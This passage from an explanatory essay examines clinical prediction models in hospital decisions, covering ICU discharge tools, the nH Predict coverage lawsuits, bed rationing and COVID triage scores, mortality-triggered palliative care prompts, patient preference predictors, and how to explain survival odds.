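The threshold depends on what staff can do for patients above it. With a threshold of 6 percent, holding patients back is worthwhile if preventing one return or death is worth about 16 unnecessary delays, assuming a delay always prevents the event. If a delay prevents it only one time in four, preventing one event has to be worth about 66.

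*Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge* proposes software that notifies clinicians when patients are clearly ready to leave intensive care and provides more detailed estimates for high-risk patients. A clinician should confirm the move even in the clear cases, because these models learn what happens after discharge only from patients doctors already judged fit to leave. If a hospital used such a model to discharge patients earlier than its doctors would, it would be relying on the model's predictions where there is the least evidence to support them.

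### The Amsterdam model

The best-studied tool of this kind is Pacmed Critical, the approved product mentioned earlier. *Explainable Machine Learning on AmsterdamUMCdb for ICU Discharge Decision Support* (2021) describes the original model, which predicts return to the ICU or death within seven days. Its developers trained it on 14,105 admissions to one Amsterdam hospital and tested it on 3,929 later ones, with an AUC of 0.78. At a threshold of 6 percent, its sensitivity was 0.72 and its specificity 0.70, and 15 percent of the patients it flagged returned or died.

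The implications for 1,000 discharges depend on how many patients return or die. The rate was 5.3 percent in the training data, but the 15 percent figure implies a rate of about 7 percent in the test data. Dam and colleagues found rates from 5.9 to 7.1 percent in their three hospitals.

| Per 1,000 discharges | If 5.3% return or die | If 7% return or die |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and return or die | 38 | 50 |
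| Flagged, but do well | 284 | 279 |
| Not flagged, but return or die | 15 | 20 |
| Not flagged, and do well | 663 | 651 |
| Risk among flagged patients | 12% | 15% |
| Risk among patients not flagged | 2.2% | 2.9% |

At the higher rate, the tool therefore separates patients with a risk of about one in seven from patients with a risk of about one in 35. That is useful, but keeping every flagged patient for another day would be expensive. It would take 329 ICU days per 1,000 discharges in a hospital where the average stay was about three days, so the ICU would need roughly a tenth more capacity. Watching those 329 patients more closely on the ward would cost less.

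Using past records, the developers projected that changing discharge practice for specific groups could reduce returns and deaths by 14 percent, or about 10 per 1,000 discharges at the higher rate. This projection is not a measured effect on patients.

The model was also less accurate at a new site. In *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023) tested it in Leiden, about 40 kilometers away. Its AUC there was 0.72, and its estimates were poorly calibrated. Retraining on local patients raised the AUC to 0.79, and recalibration corrected the estimates. At a threshold of 5 percent, the retrained model's net benefit was 0.035, equivalent to finding 35 of the 57 readmissions and deaths per 1,000 discharges with no false alarms. At a threshold of 20 percent, the net benefit was only 0.005.

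Dam and colleagues found that models trained at the two other hospitals overestimated the risk for heart surgery patients in Amsterdam. These patients usually recover predictably, and only 2.2 percent returned or died, but the models gave them average risks of 6.0 and 8.5 percent. A threshold of 6 percent would have put the average heart surgery patient at or above the limit for concern, even though the true risk was far lower. The researchers had deliberately left the models uncalibrated to see how they would perform at a different hospital. They also excluded patients who had refused resuscitation or a breathing tube, so the results do not cover the woman if she decides that she never wants a ventilator again.

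### Rules that a doctor can read

In August 2026, researchers in Leiden announced a model that presents the reasons for its output as short rules. Leiden Bio Science Park's *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready* reports that the model learned from ten years of ICU data and sorts patients into five risk groups. A doctor can check each rule on its own. Patients in one group, whose white blood cell count had risen sharply in the 24 hours before discharge, returned to the ICU more than three times as often as average.

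If the average return rate is near the 4.7 percent that de Hond and colleagues found at the same hospital, about 14 in 100 of these patients return. Most do not, so the rule is a reason to look for an infection rather than to cancel the move. A doctor may also know of a harmless reason for a high count, such as steroid treatment. The researchers announced the model in ICT&Health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) as support for the doctor's decision, and the hospital had not yet put it into use.

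*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, by Wu, Shirley and colleagues, describes another model, which estimates every hour whether a patient could leave without returning or dying within 72 hours. Patients whom doctors discharged when the model classified them as unready had 2.32 times the risk of a bad outcome, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.9. This is an association, so keeping those patients longer might not have helped, and doctors may have moved some of them because the unit was full. The model ranked patients well, but its probabilities need improvement. Its Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have received by giving every patient a 50 percent chance.

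### Daily discharge predictions in seven hospitals

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of a hospital discharge tool in daily use. Every morning, models at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut estimate each patient's chance of leaving within 24 hours and within 48 hours. A green alert appears when the 24-hour estimate passes 25 percent or the 48-hour estimate passes 40 percent. Both thresholds were originally 50 percent, but after three months the staff asked for more alerts. At the main hospital, lowering the thresholds raised the share of discharges that the alerts predicted from 60 to 75 percent, but the share of alerts followed by a discharge within 48 hours fell from 70 to 62 percent.

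These models predict whether the hospital will discharge a patient, not whether it should. They may give a low estimate to a patient who is well enough to leave but has no one to care for her at home, and a high estimate to the kind of patient doctors tend to send home too early. The data are also up to eight hours old by the time staff see them, so if the woman developed a fever at three in the morning, her alert could still be green at eight.

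Na and colleagues measured the effect on length of stay by comparing 15 hospital units that had adopted the tool with 12 that had not fully done so, over the same three months of each year.

| Average stay in days | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units that adopted the tool | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 | +0.22 |
| Comparison units | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 | +0.89 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.67 days, which the researchers take as the tool's effect. Stays in the units that used the tool did not get shorter over the two years, so the whole benefit depends on assuming that without it they would have lengthened as much as stays in the comparison units. That may be true, since both groups were general medical and heart units, but a few very long stays or a new shortage of nursing home places could have affected one group more than the other. Some doctors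 in the comparison units also saw the predictions, which would make the estimate too low.

The paper's result on safety is weaker. Among patients who went home, those with a green alert were 3.07 percentage points less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. But these figures come from before the hospitals deployed the models, so the tool cannot have caused the difference. Patients who are recovering smoothly are easier to predict and less likely to come back. The analysis of the tool's effect covered length of stay, but a hospital that shortens stays also needs to count later returns and deaths, or it may miss harm caused by the shorter stays.

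### nH Predict and the end of rehabilitation

The woman might go from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing and physical therapy before she returns home. Many older people in the United States have Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of the public Medicare program. The insurer can stop paying for a stay in a nursing facility. The court in a case against the insurer Humana noted in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) that a patient whose coverage ends before her doctor's discharge date may have to pay for the care herself or go without it.

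The dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which manages such care for insurers and now belongs to UnitedHealth. The tool compares a patient with earlier ones, who number about six million according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists what the tool estimates: the length of the stay, the patient's likely physical gains, the help she will need afterwards, her risk of returning to hospital and where similar patients went next.

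The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors to end coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites reporting on internal documents with a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. Such a projection is at best an average, and many patients will need longer no matter how good the model is.

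UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. It says care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use the estimates to plan for discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing a stay. According to the company, a coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them, and only a physician can end coverage, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. Even on this account, the estimate affects how soon someone asks whether the stay should end.

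The widely quoted "90 percent error rate" comes from appeals, so it doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. The complaint says that patients won about 90 percent of their appeals but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, and JD Supra reports the same figures from the case against Humana. Of 10,000 refusals, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. We don't know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, so the true error rate could be almost anything. People probably appeal when their case is strong, which would make 90 percent too high, but some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal at all.

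According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a US Senate investigation confirmed that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time, we cannot tell from the increase how much the software contributed.

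No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, but not its source code. Since then, the two sides have argued about money. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review, and opposes UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defense to that theory.

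The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected customers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) puts the trial-ready date at around December 6, 2027. In the Humana case, the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) lists four surviving claims, including breach of contract and fraud, and the case was still active in February, when the parties filed a *Joint Status Report* (2026).

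### The price of the last bed

So far, each decision has concerned one patient. When the ICU is nearly full, giving the woman a bed may keep out someone else. The doctors should then admit her if

benefit − burden > (chance that her admission keeps out another patient) × (that patient's net gain from the bed)

The right side is in effect the benefit the next patient loses while the bed is occupied. It also applies to decisions about when a patient leaves, since each extra day occupies a bed. Suppose that the next patient would gain 20 points after subtracting the burden, and that one more ICU day would lower a recovering patient's risk of death by a quarter, with a burden of 1 point.

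| Chance of keeping out the next patient | Benefit needed for admission | Risk of death above which another day is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 4% |
| 10% | 7 points | 12% |
| 50% | 15 points | 44% |

The woman's 12-point benefit is enough for a bed in the first two rows but not in the third. A recovering patient with an 8 percent risk of death should stay on a quiet night but leave when there is a 10 percent chance that someone else will need the bed. When beds are short, patients need a larger benefit to be admitted and must accept a higher risk at discharge. A discharge tool with a fixed threshold of 6 percent cannot be right on both nights. Hospitals should also avoid discharging patients so early that many come back, because each return takes up a bed for several more days.

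To estimate this price, a hospital needs to forecast how many patients will need intensive treatment. Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026), in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, make this forecast to plan nurse staffing rather than beds. They add up the patients' individual risks and plan for the expected number plus 1.28 standard deviations. If 30 patients each have a 20 percent risk, the expected number is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the hospital would plan for 9 patients. In simulations with adjusted risks, planning only for the expected number cost 15 percent less than this method but left 38 percent more unmet need.

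Uncertainty matters here in a way it did not for a single placement. Average demand for beds is a poor guide on its own, because an unexpected empty bed costs some money, while an unexpected tenth patient for nine beds may die. Yang and colleagues assume that patients deteriorate independently. In an epidemic they do not, so the real spread in demand is wider than this assumption implies.

### Who gains most from a bed

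Suppose four patients need the last two ICU beds. The figures are invented, and the burdens of treatment are left out.

| Patient | Survival in the ICU | Survival on the ward | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 50 with mild pneumonia | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Woman of 60 with severe asthma | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| The 82-year-old woman | 37% | 25% | 12 points |
| Man of 70 with liver failure | 15% | 13% | 2 points |

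If the hospital chooses the patients most likely to survive in the ICU, it admits the first two and gains a total of 29 points. If it chooses those most likely to die on the ward, it admits the last two and gains 14. If it chooses by benefit, it admits the woman with asthma and the 82-year-old and gains 37. Ranking by survival wastes a bed on a man who would probably live anyway. Length of stay can also change the order, because a patient who needs a bed for 20 days may keep out several others.

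However, estimates of benefit are imprecise. Suppose another patient's estimated benefit is 9 points, compared with the woman's 12, and each estimate has a standard error of 10. If the errors are independent, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 14, and the chance that the woman would gain more is only about 58 percent. Noisy estimates also exaggerate differences. If true benefits vary between patients with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best estimate of the true difference is only about a fifth of the estimated 3 points, or 0.6 points.

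Choosing the patient with the higher estimate would save slightly more lives on average, but drawing lots would lose only 0.3 points and would give both patients an equal chance. The best reason to treat close cases as ties is that this would limit the damage if the model consistently underestimated some group, whose members would otherwise lose every close comparison.

Overlapping intervals alone are not enough to treat two patients as tied. Two estimates from the same model may share an error, which cancels out when doctors compare them, so the ranking can be more reliable than the intervals suggest. A patient at 12 points may also tie with one at 9, who ties with one at 6, even though 12 and 6 are too far apart to tie. A hospital therefore has to fix its score bands in advance and accept that two similar patients will sometimes fall into different bands.

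### Crisis rules during COVID-19

When hospitals feared running out of ventilators in 2020, many American crisis plans ranked patients partly by SOFA, the organ failure score described earlier. White and Lo (2020) proposed one influential version in *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. It gave patients points based on their SOFA score range and any serious long-term illness, and those with the fewest points had priority. It did not exclude any group of patients outright.

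SOFA predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly. Raschke and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality of Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia*, calculated it for 675 patients shortly before they went on a ventilator. Its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone. These patients mostly had severe failure of one organ, the lungs, so a score that adds up scores for six organs could hardly tell them apart. SOFA would have been an unreliable guide to which patients would survive, and even less reliable as a guide to which would benefit from treatment.

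Ashana and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, applied the score to the records of 113,158 patients with sepsis or failing lungs. It overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulation, crisis rules based on the score wrongly kept 9.4 percent of all Black patients out of the highest priority group. Part of the error came from creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. Long-standing kidney disease raises creatinine and is more common among Black Americans, so the score can count an old condition as a new organ failure. Leaving creatinine out reduced the racial difference.

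### Lotteries and priority rules

In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, Emanuel and colleagues (2020) argue that hospitals should save the most lives and the most years of life, and choose at random between patients with similar prospects. They reject first-come, first-served allocation because it favors people who live near a hospital or fall ill early. They would also give health workers priority because they help to save others and are hard to replace.

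White and Lo instead break ties by preferring younger patients, who have had less chance to live through life's stages, and use a lottery only if patients are still tied. The 82-year-old would lose almost every tie under that rule. A defender of the rule can reply that the older patient has already lived through stages of life that a 30-year-old would miss. This argument has some force when both would gain equally from the bed, but it is a view about fairness, and a hospital that adopts it should say so instead of hiding it in a survival score.

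A lottery among all patients, whatever their prospects, would treat everyone equally, but more patients would die. In the example with four patients and two beds, a lottery would gain 21.5 points on average, compared with 37 for ranking by benefit. That loss is hard to defend when the estimates are good. The case for a lottery gets stronger as the estimates get worse, and with a score like SOFA in COVID-19, much of the apparent loss would not have been real. A reasonable rule would give beds first to patients who clearly stand to gain more and draw lots among the rest. It would group patients with similar estimates into bands as wide as the errors found in local patients, with those errors checked separately by race and age.

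## Opening conversations about palliative care

Every placement so far has depended on invented figures for how much the woman would mind intensive care. Only she can supply the real ones, and if her breathing fails tonight, she may be unable to speak for days, or ever again. A mortality prediction can help staff see which patients they should talk to soon, but it is much less suited to deciding what treatment those patients should have.

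### Three uses of a mortality prediction

A hospital can use a high predicted risk of death to prompt a doctor to ask about a patient's goals, to offer a consultation with palliative care specialists, or to justify limiting treatment, for instance by not offering a ventilator. A mistake can do far more harm in some of these uses than in others.

| Use | Cost of a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Reasonable trigger |
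|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about goals | Half an hour, perhaps some distress | Mostly, since the patient can decline or change her mind | A low risk of death, such as 10% within six months |
| Palliative care consultation | A specialist's time | Yes | A higher risk where specialists are scarce, or symptoms at any risk |
| Limiting treatment | The death of someone who would have lived | Often not | No risk of death is enough on its own |

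By the threshold formula given earlier, a trigger of 10 percent is right if the benefit of a timely conversation with a patient who will die within six months is nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. That ratio seems reasonable, particularly as patients who survive may also be glad of the conversation. Hospitals choose quite different triggers. *Equity in Using Artificial Intelligence Mortality Predictions to Target Goals of Care* examines a program for patients whose risk of dying within 90 days is above 30 percent. A planned trial of palliative care in 48 American hospitals will enroll patients whose risk of dying within a year is at least 70 percent, which makes sense if there are too few specialists to see patients at lower risk as well.

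The risk of death is the wrong basis for limiting treatment. Among the three patients with the same 37 percent estimate, a rule that limited treatment for those most likely to die on the ward would have denied it first to the patient who would benefit most from intensive care.

Opening a conversation about palliative care also requires less certainty than deciding whether to refuse intensive care. If the woman's chance of survival in the ICU is between 24 and 52 percent, her risk of death is between 48 and 76 percent, and a doctor should talk with her at either end of that range. But if the benefit of the ICU could be anywhere from −8 to 32 points, we can't tell from the same evidence whether it is worth a burden of 5. If doctors talked about goals with 100 patients like her, 37 would still be alive in six months, and some of those might have found the conversation unnecessary, whereas refusing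 all 100 a place in intensive care would lead to about 12 more deaths.

A hospital that relies on scores also needs a rule for patients without scores. *Equity in Using Artificial Intelligence Mortality Predictions* included patients whose records held too little data for the model. Staff should consider a conversation with these patients too, because a missing score doesn't indicate whether their risk is high or low.

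### SUPPORT

Better predictions did not lead to better care near the end of life in the first large test of that idea. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports on SUPPORT, a study at five American teaching hospitals. All the patients had at least one of nine life-threatening illnesses, and 47 percent died within six months.

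The researchers first observed 4,301 patients for two years. Only 47 percent of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and doctors wrote 46 percent of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

In the second phase, the researchers randomized 4,804 patients and their doctors by specialty group. Doctors in the intervention group received each patient's estimated chance of survival for every day up to six months, the likely result of resuscitation, and the likely level of disability at two months. A trained nurse also met patients and families several times, asked what they wanted and encouraged the doctors to talk with them.

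The intervention changed almost nothing. Forty percent of patients in the intervention group discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 37 percent of the other patients. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier. The number of days patients spent in the ICU, on a ventilator or in a coma before death was 3 percent lower, with an interval from 13 percent lower to 7 percent higher, so the trial rules out a large reduction. Reported pain was, if anything, slightly worse.

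*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* lists eleven possible explanations. Doctors may have found it too easy to ignore the nurses, the intervention may have been too polite, or it may have started too late in each patient's illness. The broadest explanation is that improving decisions one patient at a time is the wrong way to improve the care of dying people. The trial cannot show which is right. But the intervention failed even though it gave doctors far more than a number, so a hospital has little reason to expect that displaying 37 percent on a screen will lead anyone to talk with the woman.

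### Prompts to cancer doctors

Later trials tried to change what doctors do at a particular moment. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested such a program at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. Every Thursday, a model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician received a list of up to six of her highest-risk patients, all with a risk of at least 10 percent. She also received an email showing how many conversations she had held and how that compared with her colleagues' numbers. On the morning of the appointment, she got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless she had opted out.

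The clinics started the program at different times, in random order. The trial covered 14,607 patients and 78 clinicians, all of whom were already trained in these conversations. Clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6 percent of visits by high-risk patients before the program and at 15.2 percent afterwards, a large increase, though most of those visits still had none. The trial cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the texts and comparisons. In Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, said that a small number of enthusiastic doctors accounted for most of the change, while others doubted that the flagged patients were at high risk.

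*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found in its 40-week follow-up that 35 percent of flagged patients died by the end of the study, compared with 3.4 percent of the rest. Most flagged patients therefore lived, which supports the doubters only weakly, because one would expect it with a threshold of 10 percent. A more serious weakness is that the model did not flag 44 percent of the patients who died.

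More prompting at the same cancer center added little. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) kept the text messages in every group and tested further measures in a randomized trial of 4,450 high-risk patients and their clinicians. With the texts alone, 11.2 percent of patients had a recorded conversation after six months, compared with 11.5 percent when clinicians also saw how they compared with their colleagues, 11.5 percent when patients instead received a short questionnaire about their wishes, and 14.1 percent with both measures.

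A prompt to start a conversation may not need a mortality model. *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care* (The ASCO Post, 2026) describes a trial in which reminders were triggered when a patient started a treatment that doctors use when the outlook is poor. Among 1,051 patients, 17.3 percent had a recorded conversation within 60 days when both patient and clinician got a reminder, compared with 10.7 percent when neither did. When the researchers also used software to search the doctors' ordinary notes, the figures were 32.5 and 22.6 percent. Trials that count only conversations recorded on a special form may therefore miss about half of them, and part of any increase they find could be due to better record-keeping.

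In *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 hospital doctors at Duke University to receive either a page and an email about patients at high risk of death or no notification. Notified doctors recorded a planning conversation with 34.7 percent of these patients, compared with 19.6 percent for the other doctors. When conversations by any clinician were included, the rates were 52.8 and 42.8 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some notified doctors may have held conversations that a colleague would otherwise have held. The trial included only 314 patients, so it could also have missed a real increase.

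Poco, Shah and Malhotra (2026), in *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, combined the trials and estimated that prompts multiply the odds of a recorded conversation by 2.2 (interval 1.5 to 3.2). If 10 percent of patients would otherwise have one, prompts would raise the share to about 20 percent. None of the 16 randomized trials in the review was at low risk of bias.

A hospital could ask doctors to confirm each alert before anyone acts on it. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospital doctors' agreement with mortality alerts hardly improved the predictions, and that filtering alerts this way performed about as well as raising the alert threshold to 50 percent. But conversations, palliative care referrals and changes to resuscitation orders were much more common when the doctor agreed. If agreement leads to these actions,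 showing doctors the reasons for an alert would be worthwhile even where it doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

### Palliative care by default

Another way is to order the consultation by default and let doctors cancel it. Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024), in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, tested this at 11 American hospitals, which adopted the system in random order. The computer ordered a consultation for every patient aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days. Healthcare Purchasing News, in *Study Shows that Default Palliative Care Consultations for Patients Increases Support*, reports that doctors canceled fewer than 10 percent of the orders, yet more than half the patients never saw a specialist. The hospitals did not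 have to hire more palliative care specialists.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar default at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. The software followed national guidelines to score patients by their need for palliative care rather than their predicted risk of death. Unless the doctor objected within 48 hours, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered a visit, so a doctor's inaction no longer prevented the offer. Doctors let the offer go ahead for 90 percent of patients, and 63 percent of those patients accepted.

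If the woman needs a ventilator, her condition will be closer to that of the patients in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The trial covered 3,500 ICU stays in which a patient with a chronic serious illness had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. One prompt asked doctors to record how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. The other asked whether they had offered care focused on comfort, and if not, why not. The second prompt, alone or with the first, increased discharges to hospice, which provides care near the end of life. The trial found no such increase with the first prompt alone, which fits with SUPPORT, where thinking about prognosis also changed little. However, this trial examined 22 secondary outcomes, and chance can produce a few differences among so many.

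### Effects on treatment, distress and survival

Conversations and consultations are worth having only if they lead to something, even if only to the patient feeling heard. The table lists the results separately.

| Trial | Conversations or consultations | Treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn prompts, 40 weeks | 3.4% → 13.5% of high-risk visits | Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life: 10.4% → 7.5%. ICU and hospice use unchanged | Not compared |
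| Default consultation, 11 hospitals | 16.6% → 43.9% of patients | More orders not to resuscitate, more discharges to hospice, same length of stay | 4.2% → 4.7% in hospital, not significant |
| ICU prompt to offer comfort care | Not compared | Discharge to hospice: 7.3% → 10.9%. Same length of stay | No significant difference |
| Default referral, Tennessee | 8.3% → 43.9% of patients | Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life: 16.1% → 6.5% | 32.7% → 31.1% within 24 weeks, not significant |

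The effects on treatment are much smaller and less certain than the effects on conversations. In the Penn trial, the odds of receiving cancer drugs near the end of life were 30 percent lower in the raw figures but 75 percent lower after adjustment. This result deserves caution because it depends so heavily on the adjustment and because drug use was the only one of five end-of-life outcomes to change. The Tennessee result is based on 14 patients in one group and 6 in the other, but it points in the same direction, which makes it more likely that conversations lead some dying patients to stop cancer treatment earlier.

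These trials show no sign that bringing up palliative care shortens lives, a common fear among families. Counting hospital deaths is an imperfect check because it leaves out patients who die in a hospice. The Tennessee trial counted deaths anywhere and found no difference, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

Much less is known about distress, which the Penn trials of machine-learning prompts did not measure. Manz and colleagues cite an earlier randomized trial in which training doctors with a conversation guide reduced patients' anxiety and depression. In Tennessee, quality of life was about the same in both groups after 24 weeks, but only 78 of the 562 patients completed a survey at that point. In a 2016 trial led by the intensive care doctor Shannon Carson, families of patients on long-term ventilation who had additional meetings with palliative care specialists were no less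 anxious than other families and had somewhat more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. How staff hold a conversation probably matters more than whether a computer prompted it.

### Any chance, or some states worse than death

Patients with the same prognosis can want opposite things. In Takvorian and colleagues' trial, 62 percent of the 1,166 patients who answered the questionnaire said they would go through "everything" to potentially live longer. More than half of the 180 seriously ill hospital patients surveyed in *States Worse Than Death* (Rubin, Buehler and Halpern, 2016) rated living on a breathing machine, being unable to get out of bed, or losing control of bladder and bowels as equal to death or worse.

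We can enter these values into the calculation for the woman. Based on the proportions from the French trial, about 15 of the 37 in 100 who survive after intensive care would keep their independence in all six daily activities, and 22 would lose some of it. The figures are 10 and 15 on the ward, and 2 and 3 at home. Full recovery counts as 1, death as 0, and survival with lost independence as u. The burdens are still 7 points for the ICU, 2 for the ward and 0 for home, so the ICU is worth 15 + 22u − 7.

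| How she rates survival with lost independence | ICU | Ward | Home | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as full recovery (u = 1) | 30 | 23 | 5 | ICU |
| Equal to death (u = 0) | 8 | 8 | 2 | ICU or ward |
| As far below death as full recovery is above it (u = −1) | −14 | −7 | −1 | Home, with comfort care |

If the woman wants any chance to live, she should go to the ICU. If she dreads dependence as much as the last row assumes, she should go home. Raising her chance of survival in the ICU from 37 to 55 percent would then make the ICU an even worse choice for her, because most of the additional survivors would have lost some independence. In practice, her view would depend on which activities she lost, since needing help with a bath is very different from never leaving bed.

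The table also shows how much the conversation is worth. Suppose the doctors think the first and last rows equally likely. Without asking her, their best options are the ICU and the ward, which each average 8 points. If they ask first, they choose the ICU in one case and home in the other, for an average of 14.5, so asking is worth 6.5 points. In the earlier example, when the ICU's benefit had a standard deviation of 10, knowing that benefit perfectly was worth 1.4 points. A half-hour conversation could improve the decision far more than any refinement of the model.

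Her answer may change. People who become disabled often rate their lives higher than they had expected, and someone frightened and short of breath may choose differently the next morning. The doctors can tell her that others have changed their minds in both directions, and ask again as her condition changes. If she is torn, a time-limited trial lets her try intensive care without committing to a long stay.

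### Predicting the wishes of a patient who cannot speak

If nobody asks the woman what she wants before she loses consciousness, her daughter will, by custom and often by law, say what her mother would have chosen. Relatives often guess wrong. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, combined 16 studies that asked patients what they would want in imagined situations and asked their relatives to predict the answers. The relatives were right 68 percent of the time.

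In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various situations, then fit a model that predicts their answers from facts such as age, sex and religion. The prediction would help the family and doctors decide. Early evidence came from testing a simple rule, which assumed that most people want treatment if it gives them even a small chance of being able to think and communicate again. In an analysis of existing studies, the rule matched patients' stated wishes about as often as their relatives' predictions did.

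Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalized version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would train a language model on the patient's own writing and decisions, such as emails, social media posts and earlier medical choices. They argue that this is feasible and ethically desirable, but they do not report a test of accuracy. Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so researchers can only compare it with what people say while they are well, or with what recovered patients say afterwards.

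High accuracy may mean little when predicting patients' treatment choices, just as when predicting death. If 80 percent of people would refuse a treatment, a model that always predicts refusal is right 80 percent of the time, but it is wrong about every patient whose unusual values would lead them to accept.

One objection is that a statistical guess does not respect the woman as a person. If she would refuse a ventilator because she watched her husband die on one, a model that predicts refusal because she is 82 is correct, but her reason plays no part in the prediction. Defenders reply that she has an interest in getting the treatment she would have chosen, however that choice is predicted, and that a relative's guess may rest on equally poor reasons. The personalized version partly meets the objection by using her own words, but she may never have agreed to let a hospital read her emails,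 and a joke about "pulling the plug" is poor evidence of what she would want with a 37 percent chance of survival.

Critics also worry that doctors would give the software more weight than the daughter. Defenders answer that it could relieve relatives of some guilt, and that families could ignore it. Both effects are plausible. The two sources might also be combined. Suppose that the daughter and the software are each right 68 percent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.68² / (0.68² + 0.32²), or 82 percent, and if they disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced. In practice their errors would overlap, for example if both assumed that very old people want less treatment, so the chance that they are right when they agree would be lower than 82 percent.

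Even at 82 percent accuracy, nearly one prediction in five is wrong. That is not accurate enough to justify withholding a treatment when a mistake would be fatal, but it is accurate enough to help a daughter who does not know what to say. A doctor can still prevent that problem for this woman by asking her tonight what she wants, what she fears most, and whether her daughter should speak for her if she cannot.

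### Explaining 37 percent to the woman and her daughter

Many people hear "a 37 percent chance" as a statement about how well they will do, or as a polite way of saying no. A natural frequency, which counts people out of a group, is usually clearer. The doctor might say, "Of 100 people as ill as you who go to intensive care, we expect about 37 to be alive in six months and about 63 to have died. I can't tell which group you would be in." She should also give the figure for the ward, 25 in 100, because the choice depends on the difference between the two.

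These words already express uncertainty about whether the woman will live. People disagree about whether to add that the 37 might itself be wrong. Riley and colleagues advise against doing so by default, noting that a single estimate is often hard enough to grasp. They cite the International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration, which advises caution partly because nobody yet knows the best way to present such information. Presenting it could also reduce patients' trust in their doctors.

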